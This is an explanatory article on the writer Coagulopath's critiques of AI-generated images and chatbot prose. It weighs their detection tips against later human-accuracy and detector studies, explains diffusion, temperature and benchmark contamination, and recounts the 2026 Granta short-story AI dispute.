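# Coagulopath's criticism of AI capability claims, benchmarks and hype

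## Who is Coagulopath, and what do they write about AI?

Coagulopath is the pseudonym of an essayist and reviewer who runs a website under that name and comments on Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose readers often debate artificial intelligence at length. When they write about AI, they mostly examine something a system has produced, such as a picture of a cow or a reply on Twitter, and explain what is wrong with it. Public argument about AI has tended to focus on broader claims than this since 2022, when image generators and the chatbot ChatGPT reached a mass audience. Companies announce new systems with demonstrations and test scores, and enthusiasts and sceptics argue over where the scores are heading.

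AI is a small part of what Coagulopath publishes. The site's reviews alone fill at least 145 pages of listings. In one review, Coagulopath complains that only two of the eleven songs on Mötley Crüe's *Dr. Feelgood* are great. In *Just for one day, and all the rest after*, a review of David Bowie's *"Heroes"*, they name the low note Bowie's voice slides to in the opening track. Coagulopath also writes fiction, including a 24,000-word horror novella.

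Some of the interests behind the AI writing also appear in Coagulopath's other work. *18,753,120 minutes into the past* shares a page with a piece on "mockbusters", cheap imitations of famous films that producers hope older relatives will buy by mistake. The AI essay opens with a similar worry about older relatives who mistake AI pictures on Facebook for photographs. In an old post on internet atheism, Coagulopath objects to arguments that people have copied from one another until only a parody is left. A spoof of help forums includes a "Person 9" who posts a wrong answer with total confidence, which Coagulopath also complains about in machines.

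The essay on comedy in the Trump years shows how Coagulopath argues. When Donald Trump won in 2016, people predicted a golden age for satirists, but Coagulopath thinks the jokes were terrible. They argue that Trump was already funny, which left satirists little to exaggerate, and that audiences wanted to cheer or boo him more than they wanted to laugh. They add that his traits were too contradictory to reduce to a type, and that jokes about his body or tastes tended to hit other people as well. Their evidence is a careful reading of a handful of sketches and some newspaper columns. They assert an "overwhelming consensus" that the comedy failed but offer no survey or ratings to support it, so although their explanations are plausible, their claim that it failed rests largely on taste.

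The last "reason" in that essay is a joke or a very short horror story in which the narrator mows a lawn and begins to bleed. It draws on the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the extended phenotype. Readers can't take everything in the AI essay literally either, since it claims that "studies show" 46% of people have upgraded to the year 2024. The quotations also need checking, because Coagulopath has admitted to a habit of wanting to change other people's words and to sometimes doing so when quoting them.

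Coagulopath can be strict about other people's numbers. In a post from about 2017, they criticized a *New York Times* bar graph of American road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The newspaper implied that various car regulations had caused the decrease and suggested that gun regulation might work the same way. Coagulopath lists other things that changed over the same decades. Rural highways were 2.7 times as deadly as urban ones in 2009, and Americans had been moving to cities. (Coagulopath puts the urban share at nearly 90% by the end, but the census figure is about 80%.) Carmakers padded their dashboards, apparently because buyers preferred it, and surgeons got better at saving people with chest wounds. Coagulopath concludes that we may learn nothing from the graph, even about cars. They don't claim that regulation did nothing, but their list shows that you can't work out from the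 graph alone how much it did.

### The missing harness

The piece most relevant to AI art is about a 1972 painting and doesn't involve AI. The fantasy illustrator Frank Frazetta painted a cover for a novel, *The Silver Warriors*, showing an armed man riding a sled behind a team of charging bears. The bears wear no harness, so they could not pull the sled. People complained, and Frazetta replied in *Esquire* in 1977 that he painted feelings, and that he had thought of the harness but left it out because it would have made "a ridiculous clutter".

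Coagulopath finds three arguments in this reply: harnesses would make the picture harder to read, a person facing oncoming bears would have no time to notice a harness, and the scene is already impossible, so one more impossibility doesn't matter. They read the first as an admission that a picture has to be legible before it can be realistic or logical. The second leads them to ask whether the viewer is inside or outside the picture, and then to bring up Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses face the camera so that the audience takes the place of the court.

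They have more trouble with the third argument. Anyone who asks why the bears don't fight each other has already stopped enjoying the painting, and a clever answer, such as that the bears are genetically engineered, won't bring the enjoyment back. But Frazetta does respect some physical facts, including gravity, since the rider has to grip the sled or he will fall off. It is unclear why Frazetta would bother with this if the scene's impossibility excused everything.

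Their answer is intentionality. Frazetta decided to leave the harness out, and he could say why. Coagulopath thinks that when people complain about unrealism in fiction, they are really complaining about a sloppy author. Coagulopath takes a second example from the writer Adam Cadre. The comics artist John Byrne had mocked Marvel for ruling that its dragons communicate by telepathy, as if that made a 200-foot dragon more realistic, and Cadre said that it did. On this view, a dragon that speaks English is just a plot convenience, while telepathy, though a thin explanation, shows that somebody wondered how an animal with that throat could talk.

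This test is hard to apply because nobody can see a decision in a painting. The evidence that Frazetta thought of the harness is his own word, given five years later, and an illustrator who had forgotten it would have had every reason to tell the same story. In practice, viewers guess how careful the artist was from the rest of the canvas.

Still, the distinction explains a lot about how Coagulopath reacts to AI pictures. Frazetta's bears lack a harness, and the AI-made cows discussed later lack flies. A photograph would show both. Frazetta had a reason for leaving out the harness, but the person who typed "cow" probably never thought about flies, and the software had no reason for omitting them. Coagulopath seems to apply the same standard in both pieces, though the AI essay does not mention Frazetta and the site's posts are undated, so either could have come first. In the AI essay, Coagulopath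 writes that even the worst human artist does not draw two totally different things at the same time. They also blame the people involved, complaining that whoever made a Facebook picture of a very old woman with her birthday cake did not spend ten seconds getting a plausible number onto the cake.

The complaint might not apply to somebody who generates fifty pictures, throws away forty-nine and repaints part of the last one. That person has made choices, and could defend them much as Frazetta did. By Coagulopath's own test, the picture should be judged less harshly, at least for the parts its maker chose.

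### The AI essay and Astral Codex Ten

Coagulopath's long essay on AI is *How to identify AI images in 2024*, a guide to the signs that give away AI pictures, with a postscript on AI text. It must date from late February 2024 or after, because it mentions OpenAI's video generator Sora and a disastrous Willy Wonka event whose advertisements had gibberish AI lettering. Coagulopath places the event in Ireland, but it was in Glasgow. They generated some of the pictures themselves, mostly with Midjourney and DALL-E 3, and found the rest on Facebook and Twitter. Because they picked the examples by hand, the collection can show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs.

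Coagulopath does not deny that the technology is improving. They open the essay by making fun of guides from 2022 that told people to count fingers, and they say that one fault they describe might be fixed "next year, or tomorrow for all I know". They also concede that every sign on their list produces false alarms and that a determined faker could remove all the signs.

Coagulopath is one of many readers who comment on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander started in 2021 as the successor to Slate Star Codex. AI is a constant topic there. According to *Anthropic*, an entry in Scene Wiki's unofficial index, 46 issues mentioned the AI company Anthropic between December 2021 and April 2026. The comment threads are long and often bad-tempered. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New York Times* that the model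 showed the limits of scaling, the practice of improving models by making them bigger. One commenter passed on the rebuttals that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model and that the users who wanted its predecessor back had missed the old personality. Another complained of a familiar trick in which developers train a model on one task and then announce that unnamed sceptics had called the task impossible. In a different thread, a reader quoted a writer who was tired of making the same points about AI and had decided to offer Alexander a bet.

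The two sides in these arguments disagree about whether a failed picture or a clumsy paragraph shows a limit of the method or a bug that the next version will fix. Coagulopath's essay shows that they read in the circles where these arguments take place. It cites the bloggers Sarah Constantin, Nostalgebraist and Zvi Mowshowitz, and under a heading about badly drawn brick walls, Coagulopath asks whether this is what Marcus means when he says that AI has hit a wall.

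### How the systems work, and how people score them

Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, the generators in the essay, are diffusion models. To build one, engineers take an enormous number of captioned pictures and add random noise to them in stages until only static remains. If $x_0$ is the original picture, then at stage $t$ it has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

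where $\epsilon$ is the static and $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the stages go on. The engineers then train a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings, to estimate $\epsilon$ from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, estimates the noise with the user's prompt as the caption, subtracts some of it, and repeats this a few dozen times. An image gradually appears.

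Most generators add a trick called guidance. At each step the program estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

With $w$ above 1, the picture moves further towards the prompt than the plain estimate would take it, and the results are less varied. This is probably partly why a request for a cow returns what Coagulopath calls "the cowiest cow that ever cowed", though the choice of training pictures must matter too. Diffusion is no longer the only widely used method. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a generator that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

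Chatbots run on large language models. During training, developers feed the model a huge body of text and adjust its settings so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model then writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Science Focus, a magazine of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, points out that the program does not always pick the most likely word. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. If "field" has a probability of 80% and "barn" 20%, the program picks "barn" one time in five at temperature 1, one in three at temperature 2, and about one in seventeen at temperature 0.5. Developers also train the model further on examples and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant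 with a recognisable manner.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might have a thousand mathematics questions, and the score is the share that a model gets right. Once someone posts the questions online, they can easily end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of such questions but has also memorised the answers to 200 of the thousand. It will get those 200 right plus 60% of the other 800, and score 68%. A model that had really improved by eight points would get the same score. Coagulopath's objection to the road-death graph applies fairly well here, although they were writing about cars: several causes can affect a single number, and they can't be separated by looking at that number alone.

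A crowd-voted leaderboard has no answer key. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena (LMSYS, a research group, used to run it, and it later took the name LMArena), a visitor types a request, reads two answers from anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A, leaving ties aside, is

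$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In *Return of the King*, a review about the *Age of Empires* strategy games, Coagulopath remarks that the gap between players rated 1400 and 1600 is as large as it is in chess. This is true of expected wins because of how the ratings are defined. A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time, for games and chatbots alike. But while a chess player wins by checkmate, a chatbot wins when a stranger prefers its answer, which may be because the answer is correct or because it is longer and more flattering.

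## How does Coagulopath recognise AI images, and do the signs still work?

Coagulopath argues that by 2024 generators made the mistakes listed in guides from 2022, such as mangled hands, crooked lines and misspelt signs, too rarely for anyone to rely on them. They suggest looking for "conceptual tension" instead. A generator's makers want each picture to match the prompt, look coherent and attractive, and comply with a moderation policy, and they have other aims that the user never hears about. If somebody asks for something ugly or incoherent, these aims conflict and the picture comes out slightly confused. Coagulopath thinks that many of the resulting "tells" (features suggesting that an AI made the picture) were getting worse as the technology improved.

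### The signs

One sign of an AI image is that everything in it is too typical. A request for a cow returns a Holstein or a Jersey in a green field, perhaps with a red barn behind it or a bell around its neck, staring straight into the lens. Real cows, according to Coagulopath, look at the photographer or the camera body, so their heads sit a little off-centre. A real cow might also have a crooked horn, a limp or a scar. Coagulopath calls such incidental detail the "reality effect", a term from the critic Roland Barthes, and suggests that a generator adds something unprompted only if it appeared often in the training data.

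Their own example of the ear tag fits this explanation badly. Nearly every farm cow wears one, so tags should appear in plenty of training photographs, yet Midjourney seldom draws them. Guidance may be part of the reason, since it exaggerates whatever the word "cow" adds to a picture, which is more likely to be horns and udders than tags.

Coagulopath also asked ChatGPT for a difficult "Where's Waldo" puzzle, in which the reader searches a crowd for one man. ChatGPT replied that Waldo was "extremely well camouflaged". Coagulopath uses the result as an example of AI's inability to be subtle, so Waldo was evidently easy to find. At the time, ChatGPT wrote a prompt and passed it to a separate model, DALL-E 3, so it was probably describing its request rather than the finished picture. Naming Waldo in a prompt also tends to make him prominent. This was a single attempt, but it shows the conflict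 of aims clearly, because a picture that hides Waldo well looks much like one that fails to include him.

Another sign is that AI images tend to leave out ugliness. Coagulopath's photograph of a real cow shows dried snot on its nose, while Midjourney's cows have clean noses and stand on clean grass. When Coagulopath asked for an ugly person, Midjourney V6 drew a fantasy goblin, SDXL (a version of Stable Diffusion) drew a rugged character actor, and DALL-E 3 refused. Midjourney's "raw" setting is supposed to switch off its beautifying, but it didn't help much, and telling the program to avoid fantasy produced something like Jabba the Hutt. Coagulopath also mentions Loab, whose pictures went viral as a supposed monster hidden inside Stable Diffusion, and points out that she is just an unsmiling woman with a skin condition.

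Coagulopath calls it a "concept merge" when a picture blends two incompatible objects. One picture from Facebook shows a cabin with a Viking boat in it. The round things on the wall have the bosses of shields, which would suit the boat, and the handles of frying pans, which would suit the cabin. In another picture, which someone on Twitter had called flawless, a girl's garment is part studded leather jacket, part crop top and part school sailor uniform.

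Coagulopath says that the software got stuck between two ideas, and the training method suggests how that might happen. Training rewards noise estimates with a small squared error, so if a blur on the wall could become either a pan or a shield, the estimate with the lowest expected error is an average of the two. Later steps usually settle on one object, but if they don't, the blend stays. This explanation is a guess about the cabin. Coagulopath never saw the prompt, so their account of it is also a guess.

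The last signs are in patterns and thin, tangled objects. Coagulopath tells readers to check bricks, roof tiles, floor planks, chain links, cables and branches, where one malformed piece is enough to expose the picture. In the image of the very old woman with the birthday cake, the top two buttons of her cardigan sit closer together than the bottom two. Coagulopath's general rule is to zoom in on the least important thing in the picture, because generators do best on the main subject.

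In a long footnote, Coagulopath applies the method to a blurry picture of five near-identical men in a parking lot. They find a hand in a T-shirt pocket that shouldn't exist and a lanyard growing out of another lanyard, and they can't think of a reason why five such men would have stood together. One man wears a wristwatch, which they call a rare case of the reality effect, but they count it against the picture because men dressed to match would have taken it off. They had counted a missing detail against the cow, so both missing and present details can count against a picture. Rules this flexible make it easy to find confirmation in a picture you already know is fake.

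### How well people do when they don't know the answer

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the essay in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, using similar generators at about the same time. They made over 3,000 pictures of people with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe's Firefly, kept the 450 that did not look fake at first glance, and mixed in 149 real photographs. Between February and June 2024, 37,568 visitors to a website judged them. Visitors recognised 76% of the fakes and 74% of the photographs, excluding pictures that more than 90% of people got right. Guessing would give 50%.

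Kamali and colleagues also sorted the faults into types. Coagulopath's complaints about typicality and beauty mostly match what they call stylistic artifacts, such as waxy skin and cinematic lighting. The merged objects and uneven buttons match their "functional implausibilities", which include slack guitar strings and a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Functional faults appeared in 58.7% of the harder pictures, more than any other type, but only 21% of viewers' comments mentioned one, while 61% mentioned anatomy. Extra time helped most with functional faults. Accuracy on them rose by 18% when viewers had unlimited time instead of one second, compared with 11% for the other two main types. So the advice to zoom in on unimportant objects was good in 2024, though most people weren't following it.

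AI images have changed since then. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, warned that by 2025 hands were no longer a reliable sign and that garbled lettering was disappearing even faster. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) inspected 100 portraits from each of five generators. It found no faulty teeth, pupils, earrings, clothes or glasses in the portraits made through GPT-5, but more than half of the faces looked "overly perfect and idealized", and between a fifth and a half of the portraits had oversimplified backgrounds.

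They then tested 524 people. Before any training, two groups who saw GPT-5 portraits one at a time got 75% and 82% right. The equivalent groups for StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, got 57% and 58%. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design in which one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Its faces have small local flaws, while untrained viewers can apparently notice GPT-5's polish straight away. For portraits, then, the beauty and typicality that Coagulopath complains about have remained useful signs for longer than broken details. Guo and colleagues studied only faces, so their results don't show whether AI images still get brick walls and chain links wrong.

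Their training results are less encouraging for general guides. A lesson covering all five generators left accuracy on single GPT-5 portraits almost unchanged (75.1% before, 75.7% after) and reduced it by nearly seven percentage points for Stable Diffusion 3.5. A lesson about GPT-5 alone raised accuracy from 82% to 94%. Coagulopath's list is a general guide, and people who see a picture on Facebook usually don't know which generator made it.

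The public scored even higher in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Its 1,664 volunteers were right 85% of the time about portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 produced in July 2025. Among phone users, those who said they looked at texture did four points better than others, and those who looked for a painting-like appearance did about two points better. A later reanalysis by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, found that people who said they relied on eyes or abnormal text did slightly worse than the rest. In that reanalysis, accuracy was 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties, which gives some support to Coagulopath's worry about older relatives.

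Other experiments found much lower accuracy. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments from an online game Microsoft ran in August 2024, and players were right only 62% of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on a mixture of photographs and Midjourney v7 pictures, and they scored 54%. These results don't really contradict the 85%, and I'd guess the choice of pictures explains most of the gap. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most convincing picture, while Guo and colleagues used direct outputs without retouching. Both Guo and colleagues and Kim and Kim also took their real faces from a collection of Flickr photographs, which probably makes a polished fake stand out more.

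The Microsoft game also shows that distrust of perfect pictures can lead people to mistake real photographs for AI images. Of more than 1,000 images, only three fooled over 80% of players, and all three were real photographs. The one that fooled the most players showed American troops in Afghanistan, with odd light and a helicopter's rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter. Only 12.6% of players thought it was real. Coagulopath concedes that staged photographs will raise the same suspicions.

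### Can better prompting remove the signs?

Coagulopath anticipates the objection that five seconds of prompt engineering would defeat every clue on the list. They largely agree, and add that fakers can also use Photoshop and inpainting (having an AI redraw one part of a picture). But they hope most fraudsters are too lazy to bother.

Five seconds was an exaggeration in 2024. Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their selected fakes and ran the same prompts again at least 11 times each, without choosing among the results. The selected fakes were harder to spot than 84% of the new pictures, but in 21 of the 39 cases the best new picture was at least as deceptive as the selected one. A faker therefore needed to make about a dozen attempts and be able to pick out the best result. The subject also mattered. Plain portraits of a faculty member tended to be convincing, but pictures of an astronaut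 posing with her husband and two toddlers did not.

Avoiding the usual AI look had probably become easier by late 2025. Pavão's sample prompts use a low value for Midjourney's stylising control and the same "raw" setting that had done little to help Coagulopath generate an ugly person. Participants recognised only 52% of the fakes, though the two tests aren't equivalent, since Pavão asked for ordinary men and women. Roca and colleagues found that the fakes that most often fooled players looked realistic but unprofessional, and they note that users can request an amateur style in the prompt.

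Inpainting is a more serious problem for Coagulopath's approach. Players of the Microsoft game classified inpainted pictures correctly less than half the time. Most of such a picture is a real photograph, so the flies, dust and ear tags are already there. The signs are therefore unreliable against anyone who makes an effort, and work mainly on pictures posted more or less as the generator produced them.

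### Video

In the essay, Coagulopath lists Sora among the inventions that set off panic about the end of truth, and expects people to learn to distrust videos as they already distrust words. They give no signs for recognising AI video, although a brick wall ought to be harder to fake there because it has to stay the same from frame to frame.

According to *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), people commenting on Sora's videos have found their own signs of AI, such as matter that doesn't behave as it should. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 20 clips each and were right 75.3% of the time, better than every automated detector tested. They had more trouble with Google's Veo 2, whose motion was more coherent, and with small edits to real footage. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), participants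 averaged 60% on 18 real clips and 18 AI ones, some from the newer Veo 3. The two studies' clips differ too much for the scores to show a decline in accuracy. Participants in the later study often mistook real nature footage for AI, and landscapes were also among the categories people judged least accurately in the Microsoft game.

### The disputed photograph and the detectors

On 12 October 2023, the office of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu shared a photograph of what people believed to be a burned baby. Some people claimed that it was AI-generated, and a note attached to a post by the commentator Ben Shapiro said that a "GAN detector" had proved this. Coagulopath judged that it was not AI-generated. They argued that the smudges of ash on some rails and the dust along a skirting board looked too incidental, because dirt in AI images tends to look arranged. They also argued that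 a generator would have produced an unmistakable baby, but the subject of this photograph was hard to recognise. They allowed that someone could have faked the picture by other means, though they saw no reason to think so.

The second argument seems better because it relies on typicality, which generators of that period showed so strongly. The smudges are weaker evidence. Coagulopath says they thought "real" at a glance, so they may have picked out the details afterwards to justify that verdict. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in AI models that they asked to judge portraits and explain their answers. Mentioning over-smooth skin mostly went with answering "fake", so when a model mentioned it, its accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on fakes and 78 points lower on real photographs.

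Coagulopath says of AI image detectors, "They do not work." Their evidence is that other people cropped a few pixels from the photograph, submitted it to the same detection website and got the opposite verdict. Kamali and colleagues review research that supports this criticism, showing that cropping and compression can make some detectors little better than guessing. Roca and colleagues report over 95% accuracy for Microsoft's own detector, but *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) records a drop in existing detectors' performance on pictures from the newer generators GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

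Without qualification, though, the claim is now out of date. Kim and colleagues gave 19 general-purpose AI models the same portraits that the human volunteers had judged. The best of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 roughly equalled adults in their twenties and thirties. A month later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, ahead of every age group. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 fakes, but it also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. Across all the models, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different practice examples.

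False alarms matter a lot when most pictures are real. If 50 pictures in 1,000 are fake, a detector that performs as Claude Fable 5 did will flag all 50 fakes and about 216 of the 950 real photographs, so roughly four in five flagged pictures will be real. Coagulopath was right that one website's verdict could not settle the argument over the photograph, although detectors can be better than Coagulopath allowed.

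### Asking where a picture came from

Coagulopath also recommends some questions that don't depend on how the picture looks. Where did it come from, and who took it? Has the person sharing it earned any trust? How easy would it be to fake, and would anyone benefit? (Readers who are unsure should assume "very easy" and "yes".) Could anyone have taken the photograph? They also ask whether there are photographs from other angles, and doubt that the Pope would go out in a puffer jacket and be photographed exactly four times, since Midjourney produces pictures in sets of four. Asking about other angles is probably less useful now, because a faker can generate those too.

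Coagulopath applied the last test to a picture of a pelican, supposedly taken by a drone. The body looked AI-generated to them, with a covering somewhere between fur and feathers, but the head was so detailed that they wondered whether someone had pasted it in from a photograph. They rejected the picture anyway, because a drone was very unlikely to have caught the bird so sharply, perfectly framed and lit. A better generator could fix the feathers but would not make the drone story more believable.

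## What does Coagulopath find wrong with chatbots' writing?

The 2024 essay ends with a postscript on AI text. Chatbots rarely misspell anything, so Coagulopath looks for faults of style, much as they did with images. They complain that every chatbot has a voice, and that chatbots rely on adjectives that fit almost anything and misjudge the tone of conversations.

### A recognisable voice

Coagulopath considers ChatGPT's prose the most distinctive writing style on earth, though people often call it bland, and claims to recognise it within a sentence or two. They borrow a description from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who compared it to a human resources manager's fantasy of how people talk. It is peppy and slightly smug, and it qualifies everything to avoid giving offence. Among other chatbots, Gemini often writes sentences of the form "it's more than just X, it's Y", and Grok's insults tend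 to begin "you're like a walking talking". Many smaller models sound like ChatGPT because their developers trained them on its output.

Coagulopath illustrates the voice with a paragraph, typed from memory, about "skub", a meaningless word that people feud over in a webcomic. The paragraph compares skub to a haunting symphony and ends with a call for solidarity between the pro-skub and anti-skub camps. It is a good parody, but that makes it awkward evidence, because a human wrote it and it has nearly every sign on their list. It also includes the line that skub "is more than just a word. It's a philosophy", a construction they later attribute to Gemini.

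Single phrases are therefore a poor guide to which model wrote something, but whole texts are a good one. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It picked the right model for 97.1% of answers it had not seen, when guessing would give 20%. Much of the difference lay in how often each model used particular words, and the classifier still worked after another model had reworded, translated or summarised the answers. This is strong evidence that the models have distinct voices, but weaker evidence that people can recognise them, since software can use differences in frequency too small for a reader to notice.

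### "Captivating", and the worship of vagueness

Coagulopath treats "captivating" as the typical filler adjective. It means able to attract and hold interest, which is true of sunsets, car wrecks and crossword puzzles. A writer who uses it has not said what makes the thing interesting. Coagulopath thinks readers often fail to notice because they supply the missing meaning themselves. For example, everyone has some idea of a "haunting melody", so the phrase can seem profound.

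The way chatbots choose words may explain some of this. Suppose that writers describing a certain violinist use "captivating" 30% of the time and otherwise choose among fourteen more specific adjectives, each with a probability of 5%. A program running at temperature 1 will write something specific in 70% of cases. At temperature 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives "captivating" a share of

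$$\frac{0.30^2}{0.30^2 + 14 \times 0.05^2} = 72\%$$

No single specific word was as common as the general one, although the specific words together were more than twice as common. Training on people's ratings probably also favors the general word, because raters seldom object to a word that fits.

Coagulopath connects the habit to "Ra", the blogger Sarah Constantin's name for "the drive to idealize vagueness and despise clarity". Her essay *Ra*, which predates ChatGPT, takes the name from the Egyptian sun god and uses religious praise as its example. Worshippers call a god glorious, mighty and exalted, but these words say only that the god is wonderful. Coagulopath writes that ChatGPT appears to speak dozens of languages but really speaks only Ra.

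The comparison works for the adjectives, but Constantin's essay is mostly about people and institutions. Ra is supposed to explain why someone wants prestige more than money, or admires an organisation full of brilliant employees without knowing what it does. OpenAI is one of the essay's examples. People driven by Ra avoid being specific and get angry when pressed. ChatGPT usually apologises and supplies some details when pressed, so its vagueness looks more like a default habit than a motivated one.

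### Eleven replies to François Chollet

Coagulopath illustrates the complaint about tone with an exercise. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the ARC series of reasoning tests, had posted on Twitter that generative AI makes culture narrower and more derivative, and that people would eventually get bored of it. Coagulopath lists eleven replies to the post, says an AI wrote one of them, and asks readers which.

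Most of the replies are short and a bit careless. One person writes "Very well said", another compares the problem to sports betting, and a third posts something unintelligible about a trojan. The eighth reply begins with "Certainly", concedes that generative AI can seem limiting, then continues, "However, shifting perspective, we may see it as a tool". It ends with a comparison to a kaleidoscope and says that our interpretation of the output "truly shines".

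Coagulopath is right that the eighth reply doesn't look like a Twitter reply. The problem is that it would fit under almost any post about AI and creativity, not that it is too long. The tenth reply is longer, but its author quotes Chollet's prediction back and asks what could show within a decade whether it was true. Coagulopath's explanation is that people adjust their writing to the company they are in, while a chatbot usually has no information about where its text will end up. They also object that kaleidoscopes don't shine, which is a little unfair, since the reply says that our interpretation shines, but the purpose of the kaleidoscope is still unclear.

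The exercise is flawed as a test because Coagulopath gives no evidence apart from style that an AI wrote the eighth reply, or that people wrote the other ten. A bot that posted "We get bored too quickly" would have passed as human. Readers also know from the start that exactly one reply is by an AI, which nobody knows on Twitter.

### Asking for a different style

Coagulopath thinks that chatbots overdo the style when told where their text will appear and how people write there, which can give them away faster than their normal voice would. When they asked Gemini to reply like posters on a forum about the podcast *Red Scare*, one reply began, "The hot take I didn't know I needed."

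They only named a style, though, and showing the model examples may work better. The fiction writer Tomas Bjartur put all of their own stories into Claude's prompt, asked for a new one with the same humour and feeling, and called the result "good enough to be mildly dispiriting" in *Experiments With Sonnet 4.5′s Fiction*. Bjartur repeated the experiment with a later model in *Experiments With Opus 4.6′s Fiction* and found a significant improvement, but thought only one joke was funny. The model also returned to a therapy setting without being asked. These are one writer's informal impressions, but they suggest that models had become better at imitation than Coagulopath found, though their choice of subject could still be predictable.

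Coagulopath admits that some AI replies would pass as human. But they argue, as they did about brick walls, that an observant reader needs only one failed reply to catch a bot. If each reply has a 95% chance of passing, a bot that posts twenty has only a 36% chance of going undetected. But by the same arithmetic, a reader who wrongly suspects 5% of human replies has a 64% chance of mistaking at least one person for a bot by the twentieth reply.

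### How well readers do

The best support for Coagulopath's confidence is *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles, decide whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explain why. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and o1. The researchers tried to disguise the style of some of these by paraphrasing the text or telling the model to sound human.

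People who seldom used chatbots did little better than guessing. But the majority verdict of five people who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article in 300, which beat most of the automatic detectors in the study. None of the five had special training. They relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and also mentioned formality, originality and clarity, so they noticed much the same things as Coagulopath.

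This makes it believable that a heavy user could recognise ChatGPT's writing in 2024. It doesn't confirm that two sentences are enough, because the readers had whole articles, and a vote among five people removes many individual mistakes. The study also leaves out fiction, where a strange metaphor or an ornate sentence may be deliberate.

### The story in *Granta*

The best-known dispute was over fiction. On 12 May 2026, the British magazine *Granta* published that year's regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, as it had since 2012. They included "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a 61-year-old writer from Trinidad and Tobago. Readers soon said the story's style looked like a chatbot's. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "100% AI generated", according to *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize*. Another article, in the *‘AI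 mode collapse’ directory* on the essayist Gwern's website, had "very likely" in its headline.

Sigrid Rausing (2026), *Granta*'s publisher, explained in *Rausing Statement* that the magazine has no say in who wins. Its staff had asked Claude about the story. Claude's long answer called it "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but also pointed to a few passages that didn't fit. Kejera (2026) reports in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that the detection program Pangram classified Nazir's story and those of two other winners as involving at least "some" use of AI. These claims aren't equivalent, because if a writer had asked a chatbot to polish a few paragraphs, Claude's verdict and Pangram's would both be true and Mollick's would be false.

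Kejera objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English, and links to Stanford research from 2023. In that research, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of 91 essays by people taking an English test for foreign students. Pangram was not among the seven. It processed every story that has won the prize since 2012, about 75 at five regions a year, and flagged the work of only three writers. Most of the stories are older than ChatGPT, so at the 2023 error rate it would have flagged dozens. This is evidence against a large bias, but it doesn't show whether Pangram is right about any particular story. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that checks 75 human stories has about an even chance of flagging at least one.

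The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had not used an AI detector. It said that without a reliable one the prize "must operate on the principle of trust", according to ThePrint's *Did an AI-written story win the Commonwealth Prize?* After the accusations, the foundation examined the regional winners' drafts, notes, outlines and timestamped documents and concluded that none of them had used AI. It then gave Nazir the overall prize, ahead of 7,805 other entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). *Granta* ended the partnership. Nazir insists that the story is his own work. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Kevin Jared Hosein, an earlier regional winner, was angry that the foundation stood by Nazir.

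Nobody has established that an AI wrote "The Serpent in the Grove". Drafts and timestamps are better evidence than style because they bear on how the story was written. The foundation was investigating its own winner, which is a reason for some caution, but its critics relied on the prose and on software that analyzes the same prose.

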